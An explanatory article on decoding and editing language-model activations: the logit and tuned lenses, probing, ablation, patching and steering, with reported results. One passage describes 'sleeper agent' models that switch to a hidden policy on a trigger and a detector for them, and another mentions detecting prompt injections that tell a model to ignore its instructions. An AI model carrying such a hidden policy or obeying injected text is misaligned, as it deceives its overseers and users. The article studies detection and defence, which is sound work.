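# Learned decoders for language-model activations and their use for intervention

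## Reading and changing a language model's intermediate activations

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Between input and output it works on vectors, long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret by looking at them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how such networks compute their outputs, want to translate these vectors into something readable, and to change them during a run to see, or control, what the model then writes. A learned decoder is a map, fitted after the model's own training is over, that translates a vector into a ranked list of words, an answer to a question or a paragraph of description. A good enough decoder might also serve for control, since one could edit the description and write the edit back into the model. How well that works is an open question, and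 much of the answer depends on what a decoder's output is evidence of.

### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", an example from *Week 1*, the opening page of Northeastern University's course on interpretability, such a model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of these four words is one token. The model then replaces each token with a vector, called its embedding. In the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 1,600 numbers.

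The four vectors pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in that GPT-2. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

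The vector $h_\ell$ at one layer and one position is called an activation, or hidden state. The residual stream is the running vector that every layer adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, it equals the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer, and information in it persists until a later layer removes it. So the vector at the position of "the" starts with no information about trumpets, but by the late layers it can hold information that attention has moved from "Miles" and "Davis". The paper also points out that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The 700th number in the vector is therefore no more meaningful than any other direction in the space, which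 is why most methods for reading and editing activations work with directions rather than single numbers.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the last position (a step called layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For this prompt, the most probable next token is "trumpet".

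### The logit lens

Since every layer adds to the same running vector, a researcher can apply that last step early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist did this to GPT-2 in 2020 and called the technique the logit lens. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a derivation that makes its assumption plain. Starting from the activation at layer $\ell$, the model's real output is

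$$W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} \mathrm{update}_k\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum of the later updates to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The readout is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing. In the Northeastern example, the top words at successively deeper layers are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". "Thing" merely fits the grammar, "jazz" is on the right topic, "horn" is a loose name for the instrument, and "trumpet" is its exact name.

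The logit lens may not give meaningful readouts at early layers. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation overall, in which case the logit lens would produce gibberish at every layer but the last. Its success in GPT-2 is usually explained by the additive structure, which makes it easy for training to keep the same coordinate system throughout the network. The logit lens works much less well in some other models, which motivated the tuned lens.

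Even a clear readout needs careful interpretation. Wendler and colleagues reported in 2024 that when a multilingual model translates the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows English words in the middle layers. One possible explanation is that the model translates by way of English. Northeastern lists others. The unembedding matrix comes from mostly English training data and may map almost any vector onto English tokens, or the pattern may be a by-product of how the tokenizer splits words. Even if the English representations are real, later layers might not use them.

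### What a decoder learns from

The logit lens has no parameters of its own. To learn a decoder, a researcher picks a form for the map, such as a single matrix or a second language model, collects activations from the model under study (the target model), and fits the map's parameters to a chosen objective. The target model stays frozen during this training. The meaning of the decoder's output depends on the objective.

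One target is the model's own final prediction. To match two sets of probabilities one needs a measure of mismatch, and the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. Suppose the model ends by giving "trumpet" a probability of 90% and everything else 10%, while a lens at layer 20 gives 50% to each. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the model's probability divided by the lens's, then average these logarithms using the model's probabilities as weights:

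$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence here is about 0.53 bits. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes very large when an outcome that is likely under $p$ has almost no probability under $q$. It also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping them here gives about 0.74 bits. Researchers also use KL divergence to measure how far an edit to an activation shifts the model's predictions.

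In the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues insert a learned matrix and offset for each layer before the unembedding step. They train these to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final distribution rather than to predict the actual next words in the text, because training on the actual words would reward the decoder for picking up information beyond what the model itself has learned.

Another target is average causal effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues (2026), which starts from a table of derivatives recording how a small change to an activation affects the final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones. Averaging that table over many prompts and positions gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by the matrix and unembedding the result gives the tokens that the activation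 tends to promote, either as the next word or later in the text.

The remaining kind of decoder produces text and is itself a language model, called a verbalizer. Its training examples can consist of an activation, a question about it and the right answer. In an example Barez and colleagues give from LatentQA, a method of this type, the activation comes from a prompt that tells the target model to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris. The question asks how the assistant crafts its responses, and the correct answer mentions self-assured victory. Researchers can also drop the questions and score the verbalizer's text by how well a second network can rebuild the activation from it alone, which penalizes descriptions that leave out too much.

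### Adding, ablating and patching

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation while the model is running. The simplest intervention adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activation $h$, so the next layer receives $h + \alpha v$ instead of $h$. When the purpose is to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction, $v$ is called a steering vector.

Ablation removes something. To delete a direction $w$ from an activation, one subtracts the activation's component along it:

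$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Afterwards $\tilde h$ has no component along $w$, so a classifier that relies on $w$ alone can no longer distinguish between inputs. A common variant sets the component to its average over many inputs instead of zero, because the component may never be zero when the model runs normally.

Patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation saved from a run on a different prompt. If the output moves towards what the model would have produced on that other prompt, the patched activation carried information that the later layers use. A researcher can patch the whole vector or only its component in a subspace, and work on the Jacobian lens adds a variant that swaps two lens coordinates within a single activation. According to Barez and colleagues, ablation shows what the model loses without a piece of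 information, while patching shows whether that information is enough to produce the behaviour.

### What a successful probe shows

A readout can support a claim that information can be decoded from an activation, that the model uses that information, or that changing it steers the output as intended. Each claim needs its own evidence. Past work on probing shows how easy it is to mistake evidence that information can be decoded for evidence that the model uses it.

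A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from activations. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear probes on BERT, a Google model that predicts words from the context on both sides. One probe predicted whether a word begins a phrase. It was right 85.1% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 59.3%. Phrase beginnings can therefore be decoded from BERT's activations, but this doesn't show that BERT uses them, because a probe can succeed for at least two reasons that don't involve the model's own computation.

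A probe's high accuracy may reflect what the probe has memorised rather than what the model represents. An activation usually makes it possible to recover which word the model is processing, so a flexible probe with plenty of labelled examples can memorise that "dog" is a noun and "ran" is a verb without finding any representation of nouns or verbs. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appears, and training the probe to predict these labels, which it can do only by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On activations from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden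 layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units cut control accuracy to 80.6% and barely changed accuracy on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

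*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word a fixed label, which makes them trivial and unlike real language, where "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one, so the score depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Selectivity is therefore better used to flag possible memorisation than to correct for it exactly.

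Even a perfectly selective probe may find information that is present in the activations but that the model does not need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) demonstrated this with sentence encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training pairs was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from the simplest encoder with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an encoder trained on the same quantity of ordinary data and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to between 60% and 63% when encoders started from random word vectors instead. These were small models of an older type, but a large model trained on all kinds of text has even more opportunity to carry information that a particular output does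 not depend on.

Some uses of a decoder, such as monitoring, require only that information can be decoded from the model's activations. A monitor can work whether or not the model computes with the direction being monitored. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger, such as a stated year of 2024, activates a hidden policy. MacDiarmid's team took the average activation on a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes", subtracted the average for "no", and used the difference as a detector. It separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a triggered input scored higher than an ordinary one more than 99 times in 100.

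### From decodable to used, and from used to steerable

To test whether BERT used the information that probes found, Elazar and colleagues removed that information from its activations. They trained a linear probe, projected out the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common class. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Removing information about where phrases begin barely changed its accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse parts of speech (12 classes such as noun and verb) lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much BERT's accuracy fell after removal, though six data points could hardly establish a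 correlation.

The 94% baseline is so high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, accuracy started at 57.0%, and removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered it to 33.3%. Removing information about phrase beginnings still had little effect, lowering accuracy by 0.8 points. These results come from editing BERT's last activations. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, a possibility they examine in a separate analysis of its different layers. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that unchanged output never proves that information is unused, since the model may hold a second copy or reach the same answer another way.

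Ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, by destroying more than its target. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that the iterative method needed 765 projections to erase fine-grained parts of speech from BERT's activations, which have only 768 dimensions. They compared it with two less destructive methods that remove one direction per class. Mean projection removes the direction given by the difference between a class's average activation and the average of the rest, while LEACE provably leaves no linear trace of the property.

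| Property removed | Method | Directions removed | Word accuracy (from 94.12%) | Accuracy after equal random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine part of speech | Iterative | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |
| Coarse part of speech | Iterative | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| Coarse part of speech | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
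| Coarse part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |

With the iterative method, random removal harmed BERT more than targeted removal of fine-grained tags or grammatical dependencies, so the results were no evidence that BERT uses either property. With the gentler methods, targeted removal always did more harm than random removal. BERT does use parts of speech, but the effect is much smaller than the original figures implied.

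Showing that a model relies on something is not enough to control its behaviour. Nina, a participant in a 2023 training programme for alignment researchers, ran an informal test on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. With the prompt "The capital of Germany is", logit-lens readouts of the attention output first showed relevant context at layer 14. She took activations from the words "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette", scaled them by 0.7 and added them at that layer. The model then named Paris, and "France" appeared in the readout at layer 19. The same addition one layer earlier produced only the claim that the capital of Germany is "the most popular city in the world". The readout had therefore helped identify a good layer for the intervention. However, the successful edit also had an unintended effect, as the model later gave Paris as the capital of the United States. This is one hand-tuned example,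 but it shows why changing a model's output is a weaker result than changing it as intended.

The corresponding standard for a decoder is causal fidelity, which means that changing the activations it reads should change the model's output in the way the readout implies. Belrose and colleagues divide this into two requirements. Directions that strongly affect the lens should also strongly affect the model, and they should affect both in the same way. For example, an edit that doubles the probability of "dog" under the lens should produce a similar change in the model's own prediction.

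## The tuned lens: training a map to the final prediction

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, an open model family from EleutherAI. Keeping the model's last layer and skipping only the layers before it helped a little. Even with that change, an example from Belrose and colleagues shows no interpretable predictions from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers is often the token at the position being read instead. Given "Miles Davis plays the", it would predict "the" rather than an instrument.

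A readout can also look sensible and still be biased. Belrose and colleagues measured the logit lens's bias by averaging its probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the model's own averages. If the model gives "the" an average probability of 5%, an unbiased lens should do the same. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of two models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

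This bias undermines the natural interpretation of the logit lens's successive readouts as beliefs updated on new evidence. Rational beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict, but anyone who knew which tokens the logit lens underrates could bet on them and profit on average.

### From a constant to a matrix

The logit lens replaces the sum of all later updates with zero. Zero is an arbitrary choice, because the later layers may add roughly the same vector to every activation, and the unembedding step may depend on that vector being there. The first correction is therefore to learn a constant $b_\ell$ for each layer and add it before decoding:

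$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Adding a constant vector cannot help when different layers represent the same information along different directions. Suppose layer 20 distinguishes "trumpet" from "piano" along a direction $u$, while the unembedding matrix uses a perpendicular direction $w$ for that distinction. The logit lens would miss the distinction whatever constant we added, but a matrix that maps $u$ to $w$ would recover it.

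Belrose and colleagues found evidence of such mismatches by comparing how activations vary at different layers. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with such high variance that they dominate everything else. With those two removed, the pattern of variation still drifts gradually from layer to layer, and it often changes sharply at the last one. They therefore added a learned matrix $A_\ell$, which gives the full tuned lens:

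$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is called a translator. Training leaves the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ unchanged, which keeps the number of new parameters down. With the dimensions of the largest GPT-2, a new unembedding matrix would need about 80 million parameters per layer, while $A_\ell$ needs about 2.6 million. Learning new unembedding matrices also took many more training steps and often gave worse predictions.

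Training adjusts each translator to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution $p$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\Big]$$

Each translator starts as the identity map, so the tuned lens begins as an ordinary logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million in total. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

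The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction rather than the correct answer. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". The lens is then trained to predict "Sydney" from the activation. If it were trained on the correct answer instead, it would be rewarded for finding any trace of "Canberra" in the activation, even if the later layers don't use it.

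Researchers can rarely choose between these targets, because nobody knows the true next-word probabilities of ordinary text. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses artificial sequences whose probabilities are known exactly, and trains tuned lenses on both targets. It, too, warns that a lens trained on the true distribution may reveal mechanisms the model does not use.

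Training on the model's output does not entirely remove this risk. If an activation contains statistical clues to the final answer, the lens lowers its loss by predicting that answer, even if the model has not computed it yet. This may explain the evidence, cited by Barez and colleagues, that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does.

### Accuracy, transfer and early uses

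Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction quality, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability a model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Belrose and colleagues compared the two lenses on the Pythia models and on GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger EleutherAI model. The tuned lens had lower perplexity throughout, and its results varied less between separately trained models. It also had lower perplexity on BLOOM-560M, both with and without keeping the last layer. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens was strongly biased, the tuned lens was much less biased.

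A translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. In Pythia 12B, the penalty for moving a translator to another layer was smaller when activations at the two layers varied in similar ways (a rank correlation of −0.78). The penalty was also larger when a translator moved from a layer with the two high-variance dimensions to a layer without them than when it moved the other way.

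Translators also carry over to fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues tested this on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. They combined translators trained only on LLaMA with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix, and compared them with translators trained directly on Vicuna. On text resembling LLaMA's training data, using the LLaMA translators increased the KL divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. On a set of chat conversations, the two kinds of translators did not differ significantly. A lens could therefore track how a model changes during fine-tuning without being retrained at each stage.

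The tuned lens improves on the logit lens but can still miss information in an activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares it with the OCA lens, which blocks further information from earlier positions and then passes the activation through the model's own MLP layers. On the largest GPT-2, the OCA lens's prediction loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35 of 48, while the tuned lens's loss did not get that low even at the last layer. When the tuned lens fails to show a prediction, the activation may still contain the information in a form that a single matrix cannot extract.

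Belrose and colleagues also used the readouts across layers to count, for each question, how many layers a model needs before its top prediction stops changing. They compared this count with how late in training Pythia 12B learned to answer that question. Questions learned later tended to need more layers. The correlation was stronger with the tuned lens than with the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of them, detecting duplicate questions, it was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

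They also used the readouts to detect prompt injections, in which an attacker tells the model to ignore its instructions. Their detector learned what readouts look like on normal prompts and flagged prompts whose readouts were unusual. It was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler method that measured how unusual the middle-layer activations were, without decoding them, did just as well on those five. The tuned lens beat the simpler method on only one of the nine tasks.

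### Two related maps from 2023

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, trained similar maps to interpret intermediate activations more accurately, and showed that the maps could also save computation. For any two layers $\ell < \ell'$, they used linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts the later activation from the earlier one:

$$\min_A \sum_s \big\lVert A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)} \big\rVert^2$$

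Fitting each matrix took 9,000 sentences from Wikipedia. On the largest GPT-2, mapping early activations to the last layer and decoding them gave the model's eventual top token 28% to 45% of the time. Up to layer 44, this was more than 20 percentage points better than decoding the activations unchanged. If a 24-layer GPT-2 stopped as soon as the decoded prediction was confident enough, it could skip an average of 3.3 layers at 95% accuracy, compared with 1.4 without the maps. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) later made the maps smaller by passing each activation through a bottleneck with 1% of its width.

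Regression needs much less computation than training a tuned lens, but it minimises squared error rather than KL divergence. Squared error penalises mistakes equally in every direction, including directions that hardly affect the output, whereas KL divergence penalises only mistakes that change the predicted probabilities. Both papers leave a direct comparison of the two methods to later work.

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a single activation contains information about tokens beyond the next one. For example, if a model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", the activation at "in" might already contain "York" as well as "New". The experiments used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers. One method trained linear maps from a single activation to final-layer activations up to three positions later. Another transplanted the activation into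 an unrelated prompt to see what the model wrote next.

Pal and colleagues got their best results by transplanting the activation into a prompt of ten learned vectors, optimised to make the model continue as it had in the original text. This predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at some middle layers, whereas a baseline that used only counts of which token follows which scored 20.1%. The linear maps did worse, but they had only the activation, while the transplant also received the tokens between the activation's position and the token being predicted. When predicting "York", for example, it already had "New". The tests included only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, so accuracy on ordinary text may be lower.

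### Causal basis extraction

A lens can predict the model's output accurately while relying on directions that the model itself ignores. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens and then checks whether they also matter to the model. They define the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ as the average change in the function's output when $v$ is erased:

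$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{KL}\big(f(h)\,\big\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\Big]$$

Here $r(h,v)$ replaces the activation's component along $v$ with that component's average over the dataset. The search first finds the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens, then the most influential direction perpendicular to the first, then the most influential one perpendicular to both, and so on. Principal component analysis chooses directions in much the same way, but it ranks them by how much the activations vary along them rather than by their effect on a decoder.

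The next step is to erase each direction from the model's own activations at that layer, at every position, and let the remaining layers run. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. One would expect such directions if the decoder relied on irrelevant information.

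The reverse mismatch did occur, since even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. One reason may be that the lens reads each position separately, while attention in the model can carry the effects of an edit from one position to others.

Part of the correlation might also come from differences in variance between directions. Replacing a component with its average changes the activation more when that component varies more, and a larger change tends to have a larger effect on any function of the activation. High-variance directions could therefore rank high for both the lens and the model even if the two used them differently. A high rank correlation shows that the lens and the model are sensitive to many of the same directions, but not that they respond to them in the same way.

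### Stimulus-response alignment

Belrose and colleagues tested the second point separately, on Pythia 160M. At each layer, they took the ten directions with the most influence on the lens and replaced the activation's components along them with those from another randomly chosen text, one token position at a time. This method, called resampling ablation, uses values from a real run of the model, so it is less likely than setting the components to zero to produce an activation unlike any the model normally has.

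Each replacement changes the lens's prediction (the stimulus) and the model's final prediction (the response). To compare these changes, one can write the change in the log-probability of each token $v$ as

$$\Delta_{\text{lens}}(v) = \log\frac{q_{\text{new}}(v)}{q_{\text{old}}(v)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}}(v) = \log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(v)}{p_{\text{old}}(v)}$$

The paper defines alignment using Aitchison geometry, which treats probability distributions as vectors. Alignment is then the correlation between $\Delta_{\text{lens}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{model}}$ across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability under the model. An edit that halves the probability of "trumpet" and doubles that of "horn" in both predictions contributes to a high score. The score is negative when the two predictions change in opposite directions.

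Average alignment rose with depth, as expected, since fewer layers remain to change the result. The tuned lens had somewhat higher alignment than the logit lens at every layer. But correlation ignores scale, so alignment could be close to 1 even if the model's log-probabilities moved only a tenth as far as the lens's. Someone using the lens to plan an edit would need to know the size of the response as well as its direction.

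Neither test shows that one can use the lens to steer the model towards a chosen output. Both tests remove information or substitute values that occur naturally. Steering towards "Paris" instead requires finding a change to the activation that makes the lens predict "Paris", then checking whether the model does too. That change could produce an activation unlike any in the lens's training data, on which the lens and the model may disagree. Inverting the lens to compute such a change is a more direct test. Barez and colleagues consider both the logit lens and the tuned lens to be primarily decoding tools, with little use for intervention.

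The original paper includes one small attempt at control, using the lens to choose what to edit. An MLP layer adds a weighted combination of fixed vectors to the residual stream. Belrose and colleagues decoded these vectors into tokens, used an automated service to score the tokens for toxicity, and set the weights of the vectors with the most toxic tokens to zero. In OPT-125M, disabling 20 vectors chosen with the logit lens reduced the share of toxic outputs from 0.50 to 0.43, while disabling 20 chosen with the tuned lens reduced it to 0.39. Perplexity barely changed. On four other small models, neither lens led to a significant reduction in toxic outputs.

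### Tests on more recent models

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, including Llama 3 8B, to examine when a model's prediction settles. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. Later layers changed roughly 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context accumulates.

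The training objective suggests another explanation for the common tokens in early-layer readouts. When an activation contains little information about the next token, the lens can minimise its KL divergence by predicting roughly the average distribution, which favours common tokens. The guess might therefore come from the lens rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues say additional tests confirm that the lens's readouts reflect the information in early layers, but this would not show that the model itself makes a guess there.

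Their evidence on multiple-choice questions is stronger because they checked it without the lens. The readouts suggested that the model first gathers the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, and chooses between them in later layers. To test this, they patched an activation from a sentiment question, whose valid answers are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model still answered with a letter. When they patched a layer after the transition, it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch happened at about the depth where the tuned lens had shown the set of possible answers becoming fixed. The patch replaced the whole activation, and they did not use the lens to construct an edit.

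Other results are less favourable or weak. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) uses the tuned lens on Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models to test whether wrong answers settle at later layers than right ones. Of the correlations, 97% were positive, but 80% were below 0.3. *LatentLens* (2026) compares decoders on the activations that language models produce for parts of an image. The share of readouts that were interpretable was 1.8 percentage points higher with the tuned lens than with the logit lens in one of four combinations of language model and image encoder, and lower in the other three. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies when open models can be used to explain closed ones. Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made no evident difference to its results in an exploratory check with 100 prompts and a single training seed.

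The most relevant comparison for steering is in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), which tests whether a lens can be used to choose the layer to steer at. For a set of arithmetic prompts, for instance, Billa took the average activation on prompts whose answer is "9", subtracted the average on the others, and added the difference to the activations on prompts with other answers. He repeated this at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, to find where it raised the probability of "9" most. He then checked whether this was also the layer where each lens's top prediction was most often correct.

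| Type of prompt | Best layer | Logit lens's choice | Share of best effect | Tuned lens's choice | Share of best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequence | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word transformation | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

The tuned lens was better than the logit lens at showing when an answer first becomes decodable, typically detecting it two to five layers earlier, but worse at showing where steering works. Billa argues that an added vector affects the output through the model's own unembedding matrix, without the tuned lens's learned correction. A layer can therefore contain the answer in a form that the tuned lens can decode but simple steering cannot use. His argument depends on the remaining layers leaving the added vector roughly unchanged.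 This is most plausible near the end of the network, where the best layers in this experiment all lie.

The comparison covers only one model and five types of prompt, and some of the steering vectors came from very few prompts with the target answer, such as three for analogy and four for word transformation. The logit lens selected a bad layer only for geography, where it selected the model's final layer. Billa reports an unexplained drop in the logit lens's accuracy at that layer, even though it should by definition reproduce the model's own output there.

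## Editing activations by inverting a lens

A lens translates an activation into scores for words. Steering with a lens requires a reverse map that turns edited scores back into an activation the model's remaining layers can process. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) derives such maps for several decoders and compares how well they steer. The paper treats intervention as a test of interpretation. For example, if a feature stands for references to Paris, raising it should make the model mention Paris more often.

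### From edited scores back to an activation

All the decoders they compared fit one scheme. Multiplying an activation $x$, written as a row of numbers, by a matrix $D$ gives a list of features $z$. One then changes a single feature and maps the edited list $z'$ back to an activation $\hat x'$:

$$z = xD, \qquad z \rightarrow z', \qquad \hat x' = z'D^{-1}$$

The decoders differ in what a feature is and in how they get back to an activation.

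| Decoder | What one feature is | The matrix $D$ | The way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Score of one token | Unembedding matrix | Its pseudoinverse |
| Tuned lens | Score of one token | Learned translator times unembedding matrix | Pseudoinverse of the product |
| Sparse autoencoder | Strength of one learned feature | The autoencoder's encoder | The autoencoder's own decoder |
| Linear probe | One property | The probe's weights | Add the weights to the activation |

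A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary, here of roughly 16,000 to 24,000 features. Its encoder sets weak features to zero, so it is not purely a matrix multiplication. Each lens feature is a token and so already has a name, but someone has to label each SAE feature after training. Bhalla and colleagues also tested ordinary steering vectors, which have no readout, as a baseline.

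The lenses need a pseudoinverse because their matrices are not square and so have no true inverse. The pseudoinverse takes a list of requested scores and finds the activation whose actual scores are closest to the requested ones in squared error. Bhalla and colleagues set the chosen feature to a multiple of the largest feature in the list, $z_i' = \alpha \max(z)$, because a fixed value would have very different effects on different prompts.

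Suppose an activation has two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens:

$$x = (1, 2), \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = xD = (1, 2, 3)$$

The third token leads. To promote the first token with $\alpha = 2$, we set its score to 6 and leave the others alone, which gives (6, 2, 3). But no activation has these scores. With this matrix, the third score always equals the sum of the first two, and 6 plus 2 is not 3. The pseudoinverse settles for the closest match:

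$$D^{+} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat x' = (6,2,3)\,D^{+} = (4.33,\ 0.33)$$

Reading the new activation with the same lens gives (4.33, 0.33, 4.67). The first token's score rose by 3.33 instead of the requested 5, the second token's score fell, and the third token still has the highest score. Bhalla and colleagues write that any $\alpha$ above 1 makes the chosen feature dominant, which is true of the edited list but not always of the activation it produces. In this example, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 2.33 for the first token to have the highest score.

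This happens because there are more tokens than dimensions, and the imbalance is far greater in real models. GPT2-small computes 50,257 scores from 768 numbers, so for almost any edit to a single score, no activation produces the edited set of scores.

If the pseudoinverse recovers unedited activations exactly, the whole procedure simplifies to

$$\hat x' = x + \big(\alpha \max(z) - z_i\big)\,v_i$$

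where $v_i$ is the $i$-th row of $D^{+}$, here (0.67, −0.33). Editing the logit lens is therefore a way of making a steering vector. Its direction depends only on the chosen token and the unembedding matrix, and the prompt affects only its strength.

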